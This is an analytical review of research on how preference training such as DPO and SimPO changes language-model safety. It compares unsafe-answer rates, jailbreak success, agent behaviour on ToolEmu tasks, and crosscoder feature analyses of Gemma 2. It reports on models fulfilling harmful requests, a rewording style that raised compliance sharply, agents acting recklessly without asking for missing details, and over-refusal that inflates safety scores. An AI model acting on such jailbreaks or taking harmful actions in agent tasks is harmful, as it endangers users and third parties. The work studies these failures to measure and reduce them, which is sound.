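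The same checkpoint can also score differently from one run to the next. When Latif and colleagues retested the Instruct model's SFT checkpoint with the same settings, its unsafe rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% instead of 4.8% on AILuminate. Compared with that second run, the finished model after DPO is no less safe on SORRY-Bench, but it is still clearly less safe on AILuminate, with an unsafe rate of 9.8%.

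The results also depend on the judge. SORRY-Bench uses its own 7-billion-parameter model to classify whether an answer fulfils the request. By this measure, the Instruct model fulfilled 14.2% of harmful requests after SFT, 24.9% after DPO and 24.1% at the end of training, so the increase was larger and later training hardly reversed it. On a third measure, based on the moderation model Llama Guard 2, the Instruct model's grade was the same before and after DPO and slightly lower after reinforcement learning.

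Haiku is also a strict judge. When three models judged the same responses, Haiku marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. The extra unsafe verdicts were often for borderline explanations or long discussions of a harmful subject. The three judges ranked the checkpoints in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, so the direction of a large change is more reliable than any single percentage. They could still disagree about checkpoints with similar rates, such as the Instruct model before and after DPO.

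The audit didn't measure over-refusal, so these figures can't show whether DPO also made the model refuse fewer harmless requests.

### The developers' own averages

*Olmo 3* and the earlier *Tülu 3*, by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), also report safety scores for each stage. Each score is an average over several tests, and higher is better. The same tables include AlpacaEval 2, a rough measure of how much a judge likes a model's answers. The judge is a language model that decides how often those answers beat a fixed reference model's, with a correction for length.

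| After SFT → after DPO → finished | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |

DPO made all five models' answers more appealing to the judge, but it also lowered the safety average by 3 to 6 points in three of them: both Tülu 3 models and the larger OLMo Instruct model. Ratings alone would not reveal this trade-off. Greater size gave little protection, since the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 lost almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter one.

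The two smaller OLMo models don't show that pattern. By the developers' measure, the Instruct model was about as safe after DPO as before, and the Think model became safer, but Latif and colleagues found that both gave more unsafe answers. The results probably differ because the two measures count different things. The audit counts harmful answers to harmful requests, so refusing never worsens a model's result. The Tülu 3 average covers six tests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous and takes points off for refusing the harmless ones.

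If the OLMo 3 average has a similar make-up, a drop in over-refusal could hide a rise in harmful answers. Suppose a suite gives equal weight to refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. If a model goes from 95% to 91% on the first and from 80% to 85% on the second, its average rises from 87.5% to 88%, even though it gives harmful answers almost twice as often.

The Think model's low average supports this explanation. After SFT, it gave unsafe answers to only 9–14% of the audit's harmful requests, so it was presumably losing most of its points on something else, such as jailbreaks or harmless prompts. In another part of the audit, rewording alone raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled from 13.1% to 91.5%. This was with the most effective of the 20 styles that Latif and colleagues tested.

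Tülu 3's average safety score probably fell because the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. Movva and colleagues found that the labels in Tülu 3's preference data favour answers that fulfil requests violating content guidelines. The falling average doesn't prove this explanation, though, because a model can also lose points by refusing too much.

### What the preference data contained

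OLMo 3's unsafe rate rose at the DPO stage even though its developers included safety prompts in the preference data. Safety prompts made up about 10% of the 260,000 prompts for the Instruct model and 6% of the 200,000 for the Think model. The rest covered areas such as chat, maths, code and science.

How the developers built the pairs may matter more than the number of safety prompts. For the Think model, they took every chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and every rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. The idea is that the model can learn from a consistent gap in quality even when neither answer is ideal. The Instruct data combined such pairs with others that a GPT model had ranked.

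On a harmful prompt, this rule doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is safer. If the tiny model complies and the large one refuses, training on the pair makes refusal more likely. This case was probably common, since Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 0.6B gave unsafe answers to about half of the harmful prompts in their tests. If both models refuse, training on the pair can make refusals in general less likely, as Razin and colleagues found. If both comply, training favours the better-written harmful answer.

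Neither paper tests which pairs raised OLMo 3's unsafe rate. The ordinary pairs may also have contributed, since Lu and colleagues found that DPO on general helpfulness data was enough to reduce refusals. A developer could test this by repeating the DPO stage without the safety prompts, then again with only those safety pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies.

The OLMo 3 family also includes models that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, each with a different kind of reward. The version trained on general chat gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of SORRY-Bench prompts and 59.3% of AILuminate prompts, compared with 39.0% and 35.4% for the base model. Some of that increase may reflect greater competence, because a base model often rambles, and a rambling answer is less likely to give usable harmful help. The version trained to follow precise instructions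 gave unsafe answers to only 10.3% and 13.9% of the prompts. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise or lower the rate of unsafe answers, even from the same starting model.

An older study found that preference training can also make a model safer in some ways and less safe in others. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained open models of up to about 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and tested them for toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The models became better at recognising wrongdoing, which the ethics test measured, but also more biased, less truthful and more likely to reveal private information. Toxicity hardly changed. None of the five tests measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a combined score would be a poor measure of safety filtering.

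### Six objectives on the same tasks

Developers can put similar data through different training objectives, so the objective might matter as well. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared SFT and DPO with four alternatives:

- **Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)** adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so the model has to imitate the chosen answer as well as prefer it to the rejected one.
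- **KL-regularised fine-tuning** adds a drift penalty like the one in RLHF.
- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a "safe" or "unsafe" tag in front of each training prompt, and users later get the model with a tag already in place.
- **Inoculation prompting** rewrites some training prompts so that they openly ask for a bad behaviour. The hope is that the model will then show the behaviour only when someone asks for it.

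The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and several smaller or similar-sized models, on four harmless subjects: school maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They then tried five jailbreaks on each model and recorded how often it gave a harmful answer.

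Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the objective made little difference after short training runs. After long ones on school maths, SFT and DPO had made the model most vulnerable to jailbreaks and ORPO least. They conclude that the objective becomes a main influence on safety as training gets longer. Their averages for the Llama model, taken over all training lengths and all five jailbreaks, give much weaker support:

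| Successful jailbreaks (%) | School maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

The margins of error run from 1.0 to 1.9 points, so the objectives are indistinguishable on three of the four subjects. On school maths, SFT and DPO come second and third best, and KL-regularised training, which should keep the model close to its starting point, comes last. The penalty may have been too weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. The paper's claim that SFT and DPO are consistently more vulnerable doesn't fit these numbers, although averaging over short and long runs could hide a gap that appears late in training.

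The six methods also didn't use quite the same data. The rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, which SFT didn't use. The fairest comparison is therefore between DPO and ORPO, and ORPO scored 2.3 points higher on school maths. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that adding an SFT term to DPO prevented refusals from falling. However, the DPO loss in the paper leaves out the reference model. If the training code did too, the result may not apply to ordinary DPO.

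ORPO's advantage may partly reflect how little the model had learned. In the longest run on school maths, the ORPO model answered 60.0% of questions correctly and complied with 8.7% of jailbreaks. The inoculated model answered 73.5% correctly and complied with 9.3%, a much better result for someone who wants a maths model. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so a lower jailbreak rate could also mean that a model refuses more requests of all kinds.

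The methods differed more clearly on a personality test. After the longest runs, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting more often gave answers typical of narcissism, psychopathy or a manipulative character, while ORPO and KL-regularised training produced no significant change. Resistance to jailbreaks didn't predict the personality results, since KL-regularised training did worst against jailbreaks on school maths and inoculation prompting did fairly well in the long runs.

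### How much SFT had already settled

Researchers at Google DeepMind asked how much of a finished model's safety comes from the stages after SFT. They took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only SFT, using Gemini's own data. They then compared these with the production models, which had been through every later stage.

The two kinds of model scored almost the same on all the tests, which covered unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, ethical dilemmas, cheating on programming tasks, and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The unsafe rate and over-refusal both stayed about the same, so neither improved at the other's expense. The researchers had expected the later stages to matter more. They don't extend the claim to other model families, and they say future versions of Gemini may differ.

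The stages after SFT had little net effect on these scores. Preference training might still weaken refusals without the safety data or other protections that Google may have included in those stages. A developer with different preference data would have to repeat the comparison.

It also conflicts with the OLMo 3 results less than it might seem to. SFT cut the OLMo 3 Instruct model's unsafe rate on AILuminate from 35.4% to 4.8%, and the later stages brought it back up to 9.8%. Most of this model's safety therefore came from SFT, which supports focusing safety work there. But the later stages roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

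The type of SFT strongly affected safety. *Olmo 3* explains that the Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. The second round of SFT, on direct answers without reasoning, therefore lowered the unsafe rate on AILuminate from 13.8% to 4.8%, a far bigger change than DPO made to either version.

Some of that drop may have come from leaving out the reasoning, regardless of the training data. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest, although the last increase could be due to chance. Comparing a Think model with an Instruct model therefore mixes the effects of training and reasoning aloud. Comparing each version with itself before and after DPO avoids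 this problem.

### Agents that do harm while following ordinary requests

The studies so far mostly test whether a model will help someone who wants something harmful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) looks at agents, models that use tools to act on a user's behalf and can do damage even when the request is legitimate. In one task, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say by how much. A careful agent asks for the dose instead of guessing one and entering it in the medical record.

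This task comes from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and their results. A second model scores the agent's safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, so an agent that completes the task recklessly can still get full helpfulness marks.

Plaut had 27 models attempt every task, then built preference pairs from attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He used DPO and LoRA to train four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on these pairs. Some trained on safety pairs only, some on helpfulness pairs only, and some on one kind and then the other. He held out half of the tasks for testing, and never used the same model to score both the training data and the tests.

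To measure how much safety training survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is the safety score. In a hypothetical example, safety training alone gives a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone gives 1.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training gives 2.3. The persistence is then 80%, because the second stage removed 0.2 of the 1.0-point difference between the first two scores.

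In the experiments, the persistence of safety gains after helpfulness training averaged 84%, both with $\beta = 0.1$ and with the weaker restraint of $\beta = 0.05$. It ranged from 64% to 105% across models and settings. When the order was reversed, only 4–11% of the helpfulness gains remained after safety training.

DPO limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but this doesn't explain why safety lasted. In the second stage, the loss held the model close to its safety-trained version. In the first stage, it had held the model just as close to the original, and the safety score still changed a lot. Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness training didn't work very well in general. Plaut is sceptical of this but can't rule it out, because the study didn't test it directly.

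Although safety persisted, the models didn't become both safe and helpful. Across all the training runs, models that gained more in safety tended to lose more in helpfulness, with an $R^2$ of 0.77. Training on the average of the two scores followed the same trend, though that version had less data, which may have limited its results. A better result was possible, since GPT-5.1 scored about 2.5 or higher on both measures when graded by one of the two scoring models, and its attempts were part of the training data.

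The covariance theorem from Shapira and colleagues may help to explain the persistence. In Plaut's pooled data, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), so choosing the more helpful attempt didn't systematically mean choosing the more dangerous one. This suggests that helpfulness training should do little harm to safety, as was the case. By the same reasoning, safety training should do little harm to helpfulness, but it did a lot. However, the theorem concerns a model's own answers, and the pooled data came from 27 models. A small model may be able to act safely only by stopping to ask, even if stronger models in the pool can gather the missing information and finish the job.

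The 84% figure can also sound more reassuring than it should, because a model can keep most of its safety gain while its unsafe rate rises sharply in relative terms. On AILuminate, the unsafe rate for OLMo 3 Instruct was 35.4% in the base model, 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% in the finished model. By similar arithmetic, the finished model kept (35.4 − 9.8) / (35.4 − 4.8), or 84%, of the safety gained from SFT, yet its unsafe rate had doubled since SFT. The two 84% figures match by coincidence, and their baselines differ.

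Plaut's starting models had all been through their developers' safety training, but they still did badly on ToolEmu. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 1.39 out of 3 for safety. The models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of looking for the information they needed. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests hasn't necessarily learned to gather information before acting, so a good score on SORRY-Bench is weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent.

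In another ToolEmu task, a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and Plaut points out that refusing might be one of the least safe things it could do. But in most of the other tasks, a total refusal gets full marks for safety and none for helpfulness, so an agent that refuses too much will look very safe to anyone who reads the safety score alone.

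## Comparing internal features of Gemma 2 before and after DPO and SimPO

Boughorbel and colleagues compared the internal features of three versions of Google's Gemma 2: the ordinary chat model and copies trained further with DPO or SimPO. They report that DPO brought changes in "style, helpfulness, and politeness" that appear to come at the expense of safety. Their evidence for the safety loss is that safety-related features made up a 9% smaller share of the features that distinguish the DPO model from Gemma's base model. For SimPO, the share was 32.8% larger.

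Those percentages represent a drop from 18 safety features to 16 with DPO and a rise from 18 to 19 with SimPO. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and the paper didn't test whether any of the models refuses harmful requests. It therefore gives very little evidence about whether DPO made Gemma 2 less safe. The method is still worth understanding because it can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, and later researchers have worked on some of its problems.

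### How a crosscoder compares two models

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. It starts from whatever differs inside the models, whereas a behavioural test covers only the behaviours its designers had in mind. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that model diffing could have flagged the excessive sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release.

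For each token of text, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of two models reading the same text. Like the sparse autoencoder that Movva and colleagues used on preference data, it has a large dictionary of features, called latents, and uses only a few at a time. The two models share the dictionary, but each has its own vector for every latent:

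$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $h$ is a model's activations on a token, and $f_j$, which both models share, is how active latent $j$ is on that token. The vectors $d_j$ are what the latent adds to each model's activations, and each $b$ is a constant.

Suppose a latent is active when a user asks how to make a weapon. If both models represent this, both of its vectors need a substantial length. If only the chat model does, the base model's vector is no help in rebuilding anything, and its length should fall towards zero. The relative norm difference puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

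$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

A latent at 0.5 is equally strong in both models. By the usual convention, a latent above 0.9 counts as specific to the chat model, and one below 0.1 counts as specific to the base model. Above 0.9, the base model's vector is less than a fifth as long as the chat model's.

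Boughorbel and colleagues trained their crosscoders on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, near the middle of the network. Each crosscoder had 114,688 latents, about 100 of which could be active on a typical token, and was trained on 200 million tokens of web text and chat logs.

### Latents that only look exclusive

A short vector doesn't prove that a concept is missing from a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the original training method invents differences. That method keeps most latents inactive by adding a penalty to the loss, which for each latent is its activity times the combined length of its two vectors:

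$$f_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The first problem is *complete shrinkage*. If a concept matters somewhat less in the base model, the crosscoder can lower its penalty by setting the base vector to zero, even though the base model still represents the concept. The activations that vector should have explained then become part of the reconstruction error.

The other problem is *latent decoupling*. If both models represent a concept in the same way, the crosscoder can store it as one shared latent with two vectors of length 1, or as two latents, one for each model. The penalty is 2 in both cases when the latent's activity is 1. Because the loss doesn't favour the shared version, an unchanged concept may show up as one latent exclusive to the base model and another exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with vectors pointing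 in exactly the same direction.

Boughorbel and colleagues used BatchTopK, a training method that reduces both problems. It drops the penalty on vector length and keeps only the most active latents across a batch of text. Splitting a concept in two therefore takes up two of the limited places among the kept latents instead of one.

They also applied a check that Minder and colleagues devised, latent scaling, which asks how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the *base* model's activations. The check takes the latent's chat vector and finds the multiple of it, $s_j$, that best fits those activations over many tokens $x_i$:

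$$s_j = \arg\min_{s} \sum_i \big\| s\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

Repeating the calculation on the chat model's activations gives a second number. The ratio of the base model's number to the chat model's shows how exclusive the latent actually is to the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the latent, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

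To find out which of the two problems affects a latent, Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio twice more, replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction errors to detect shrinkage and with its reconstructions to detect decoupling. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model of the same family, most of the 3,176 latents that looked chat-only under the original training method failed this test, while most of those found with BatchTopK passed.

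Minder and colleagues then tested whether the surviving latents affect what the model writes. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the tested latents with the highest norm differences closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. Picking candidates by high norm difference is therefore sensible.

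The dictionary misses much of what chat training changed, though. Even the full set of latents closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference. Minder and colleagues also can't tell a new latent from an old one that has started to fire in different places.

### The comparison that found no differences

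Boughorbel and colleagues first looked for what SimPO changes by training a crosscoder on the chat model and the SimPO model. No latent counted as exclusive to either model. Most norm differences lay between 0.3 and 0.6, so the shorter of a latent's two vectors was usually at least 60% as long as the other.

They suggest that preference training after chat training works within a narrow range, mostly adjusting surface preferences without adding new internal concepts. That may be right, but SimPO may also have made real changes that were too small for this kind of crosscoder to find. Later work makes this second explanation more plausible.

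They then used the original pretrained Gemma 2, before any chat training, as the reference. One crosscoder compared this base model with the chat model, and another compared it with the SimPO model. After latent scaling, 113 latents distinguished the chat model from the base model, and 92 distinguished the SimPO model from the base model. They sorted both lists into categories and compared the proportions. The paper gives few details of the DPO analysis, but its table has the same figures for the chat model, so that analysis presumably used the same base model as the reference.

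This change makes the results much harder to interpret. Both lists mostly describe the large step from a pretrained model to a chat model, which the two fine-tuned copies share with the ordinary chat model. Measuring the effect of SimPO or DPO requires subtracting one list's proportions from the other's, but the lists come from separate crosscoders, which start from random values and may divide up the same concepts differently. The paper doesn't match latents between the lists, so the SimPO model's 19 safety latents could be the chat model's 18 plus one, or could overlap with them much less.

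In the failed comparison, a single crosscoder trained on the chat and SimPO models together represented both with the same latents throughout. This suggests that the two lists in the final result should be nearly the same, and that part of any difference between them comes from the crosscoders' training.

### Sorting the latents

Latents don't come with labels, so Boughorbel and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, the documents that activated each latent most strongly. They asked it to identify what the documents had in common, write a short label and a description of two or three sentences, and rate its confidence. They then used a second prompt to group the descriptions into 30 categories, which fall into seven classes.

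The safety class has six categories: detecting harmful content, refusing requests, detecting jailbreaks, filtering sexual content, protecting minors, and detecting stereotypes and bias. Other classes cover areas such as languages, formatting, and handling errors. The largest class, "specialised capabilities", includes writing code, role-play, business emails, and the model's descriptions of itself.

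According to the paper, Claude produced this taxonomy for the SimPO latents, so it may suit them better than the other models' latents. The researchers cite earlier evidence that language models can label latents well, but they don't report having people or a second model check these labels. Such a check matters because moving a few latents between categories would change the results.

### The published changes

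For the DPO model, the feature class for error handling and quality control grew by 32%, user interaction management by 28%, and format and structure control by 20%. Safety and content moderation shrank by 9%. Boughorbel and colleagues conclude from this that DPO made the model less safe while improving its style.

In the SimPO model, the feature categories for safety and linguistic capabilities grew by 32.8% and 43.8%. Among the narrower categories, instruction following rose by 151.7% and hallucination detection fell by 68.5%. The researchers suggest that SimPO may have reduced the model's self-monitoring somewhat in exchange for answers that sound more confident.

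They connect these shifts to the SimPO model's scores on the LMArena leaderboard, both in the ordinary ranking and with style control.

| Lead of the SimPO model over the chat model (Elo points) | Ordinary ranking | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20 | 15 |
| Creative writing | 33 | 26 |
| Chinese | 40 | 27 |
| Coding | 19 | 6 |
| Instruction following | 12 | 8 |
| Maths | 10 | −12 |

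A 20-point lead is small, equivalent to winning about 53% of head-to-head comparisons, and a 15-point lead is equivalent to about 52%. Style explains around a quarter of the overall lead, two thirds of the lead in coding, and more than all of it in maths. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. It also gives no Arena scores for the DPO model, so we can't tell from the table how much of DPO's appeal was stylistic.

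The latents don't predict these scores very well. Boughorbel and colleagues link a 17.4% fall in technical capabilities to weaker results on code and maths, but the SimPO model's coding score rose, even after the adjustment for style. None of the 30 categories covers maths. The 17.4% figure covers the whole specialised class, which also includes storytelling and role-play, and the biggest known loss in that class was in latents about the model's own identity. They also report that the SimPO model did worse in Japanese and Korean, although its multilingual latents had increased. They suggest the crosscoder's training text contained too little of those languages.

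### Recovering the counts

The tables give each class as a percentage of a model's latents, and one can work back from these to the counts. For the chat model, every percentage is a whole number of latents out of 112. The DPO figures fit a total of 109, and the SimPO figures fit 89. The safety shares are therefore

$$\frac{18}{112} = 16.07\%, \qquad \frac{16}{109} = 14.68\%, \qquad \frac{19}{89} = 21.35\%$$

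Dividing the DPO share by the chat model's gives 0.91, which is the published fall of 9%. Doing the same for SimPO gives 1.328, the published rise of 32.8%. The other classes work out as follows:

| Class | Chat model | DPO | Published change | SimPO | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 16 | −9% | 19 | +32.8% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 20 | +28% | 11 | −13.5% |
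| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 9 | +32% | 4 | −28.1% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 14 | +20% | 10 | +4.9% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 6 | −12% | 8 | +43.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | −13% | 16 | +6.0% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 28 | −10% | 21 | −17.4% |
| Total behind the percentages | 112 | 109 | | 89 | |

The totals differ slightly from the counts elsewhere in the paper, which are 113 latents for the chat model and 92 for SimPO. The chat model's seven classes also add up to only 111. Perhaps a few latents didn't fit any category. These gaps of one to three latents matter because they are as big as the changes in the safety counts.

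If each list is treated as a random sample, a standard test of two proportions gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap in the safety share at least as large as the one observed. That probability is about 77% for the gap between DPO and the chat model and 34% for the gap between SimPO and the chat model, both above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% interval for DPO's effect runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points in the safety share to a rise of about 8. The test would have detected a loss of safety latents only if their number had dropped from 18 to about 8 or fewer.

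The paper also reports that safety receives less attention under DPO (16 of 109) than under SimPO (19 of 89), but the difference is not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.22$).

DPO's gains are no better supported. The largest absolute gain, from 16 to 20 latents for user interaction, has $p \approx 0.41$, and the 32% rise in quality control amounts to two extra latents. A single chi-squared test on all seven classes gives $p \approx 0.96$ for DPO against the chat model and $p \approx 0.90$ for SimPO, so two random samples from the same pool of latents would usually differ more than either model does from the chat model.

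These tests aren't exact, because latents aren't independent draws. If the lists contain mostly the same concepts, they should look alike, and matching latents one by one might detect smaller changes. But the tests also ignore labelling mistakes and the randomness of crosscoder training, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The most striking percentages in the paper come from the smallest counts. Instruction following rose 151.7% because it went from two latents to four, and hallucination detection fell 68.5% because it went from four to one. For both, Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives a $p$ of about 0.4. With 30 categories, we should expect a few large percentage changes by chance alone. Instruction following also belongs to the user interaction class, which shrank from 16 latents to 11 in the SimPO model.

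### How shares can mislead

Shares also have to add up to 100%, so the safety share can fall even if no safety latents are lost. If fine-tuning kept all 18 safety latents and added 20 for formatting, the safety share would fall from 18 in 112 to 18 in 132. That is a drop of 15%, which is larger than the one reported for DPO.

Most of SimPO's apparent safety gain comes from its shorter list of latents. The SimPO model has one more safety latent than the chat model, but its list is 23 latents shorter, so the safety share rose by 32.8%. If the list had stayed at 112 latents, the share would have risen by only 5.6%. The share of information processing latents also rose, by 6%, although there were three fewer of them.

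The paper describes sexual content filtering as SimPO's largest growth in safety. The number of latents in that category rose from five to seven, while the total in the other five safety categories fell from 13 to 12. This net gain of one latent seems hard to reconcile with the model becoming a third safer.

Plain counts would avoid this problem but still be hard to interpret, because they weight every latent equally. A latent that is active on nearly every harmful request could matter more than ten that are rarely active. The count also depends on how finely a crosscoder divides up a concept. When Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved more of the dictionary for features found in only one model, they identified several specific pro-China narratives in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. With smaller allocations, they had identified mainly a general one.

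### What a label can't show

A latent labelled "sexual content filtering" is active on text that contains requests for sexual content, but the label doesn't establish that the latent makes the model refuse them. A model also has to recognise such a request to fulfil it, so the same latent could be involved in complying. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes. They note that researchers can test a latent by changing it and observing the model's behaviour, but they report no such test.

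Safety latents can also be narrow. Minder and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 2B that responds strongly to a user who dislikes French people but not at all to a request for bomb-making instructions. A different latent responds to requests for harmful instructions. Losing either would reduce the number of safety latents by one, but the effects on users would be very different.

The evidence for DPO's improvements in style has the same weakness, because no category measures politeness, warmth or tone. The paper infers improved politeness and style from growth in the quality control and user interaction classes, but these cover functions such as noticing mistakes, detecting cut-off answers, sorting queries and asking for clarification. The two categories closest to style, "grammar and style analysis" and "professional communication", are both in classes that shrank under DPO. Even if the counts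 were reliable, they would be weak evidence that the model had become more polite.

### The same training data, and no refusal test

The models' documentation gives better evidence about style. The researchers who developed SimPO made both the DPO and SimPO models. Meng, Xia and Chen report in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* that the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model, was 51.1% for the chat model, 67.8% for DPO and 72.4% for SimPO. The DPO model's answers were 28% longer than the chat model's, and the SimPO model's were 17% longer. Scores on school maths and general knowledge hardly changed. So DPO did make the answers longer and more appealing to the judge model.

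The two models also learned from the same preference data. According to the original card for the DPO model, reproduced in QuantFactory's *gemma-2-9b-it-DPO-GGUF*, it had the same dataset and setup as the SimPO model apart from the objective. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM chose between answers that the chat model had written. Any real difference in safety between the two models would therefore come from the objective and its settings. For DPO, the developers set $\beta$ to 0.01, a tenth of the common value, which left the model fairly free to move away from its starting point.

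These data give no reason to expect a large gain in safety. Meng and colleagues write in the SimPO paper that their method doesn't explicitly consider safety or honesty, and that UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness. In the experiments with a small OLMo model, DPO on UltraFeedback made the model refuse much less often, so a loss of safety in Gemma 2 would not be surprising. But the Gemma data used different answers and labels, and the chat model had already been through Google's own training, so the result may not carry over.

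No one appears to have published a refusal test of either fine-tuned model, and the model card reports no safety results. For the chat model they started from, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports harmful answers to 5.2% of 400 plain requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists academic safety benchmarks for the chat models, but these measure toxicity, social bias and truthfulness, not refusal.

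Running the same 400 requests on the DPO and SimPO models would fill this gap and take little compute. If the rate of harmful answers had doubled to about 10%, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance ($p \approx 0.006$). Lu and colleagues detected much smaller effects by testing refusals directly. After DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, their two models' refusal rates fell by an average of 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points, and the 2.3-point difference was consistent enough across three training runs to distinguish from noise.

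### How later methods find small changes

Later work suggests that the direct comparison of the chat and SimPO models may have failed because of a limitation of standard crosscoders. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) that a standard crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible with a limited number of latents active at once. Most of what it reconstructs is common to both models. A latent that captures a small, rare change from fine-tuning barely improves the reconstruction, so it is seldom among the active latents, even if the change has a large effect on behaviour.

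Their method adds a loss for the difference itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \big\| (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_{\Delta} \big\|^2$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model's activations, and $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain the two models' vectors for all the latents. $z_\Delta$ contains the activity of the latents reserved for differences, with the shared latents set to zero. To reduce this loss, the crosscoder has to capture what changed, even if the change is relatively small. Kassem and colleagues also train on answers written by each of the two models, because the effects of fine-tuning should be strongest in those answers.

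The method was tested on ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs about baking, a preference for cats, or harmful behaviour that spread from bad medical advice. It found a relevant latent in all ten, while earlier kinds of crosscoder, including the BatchTopK version, found one in only four to six. The changes were narrow and deliberate, so the method might work less well on general preference training, which probably alters many behaviours slightly.

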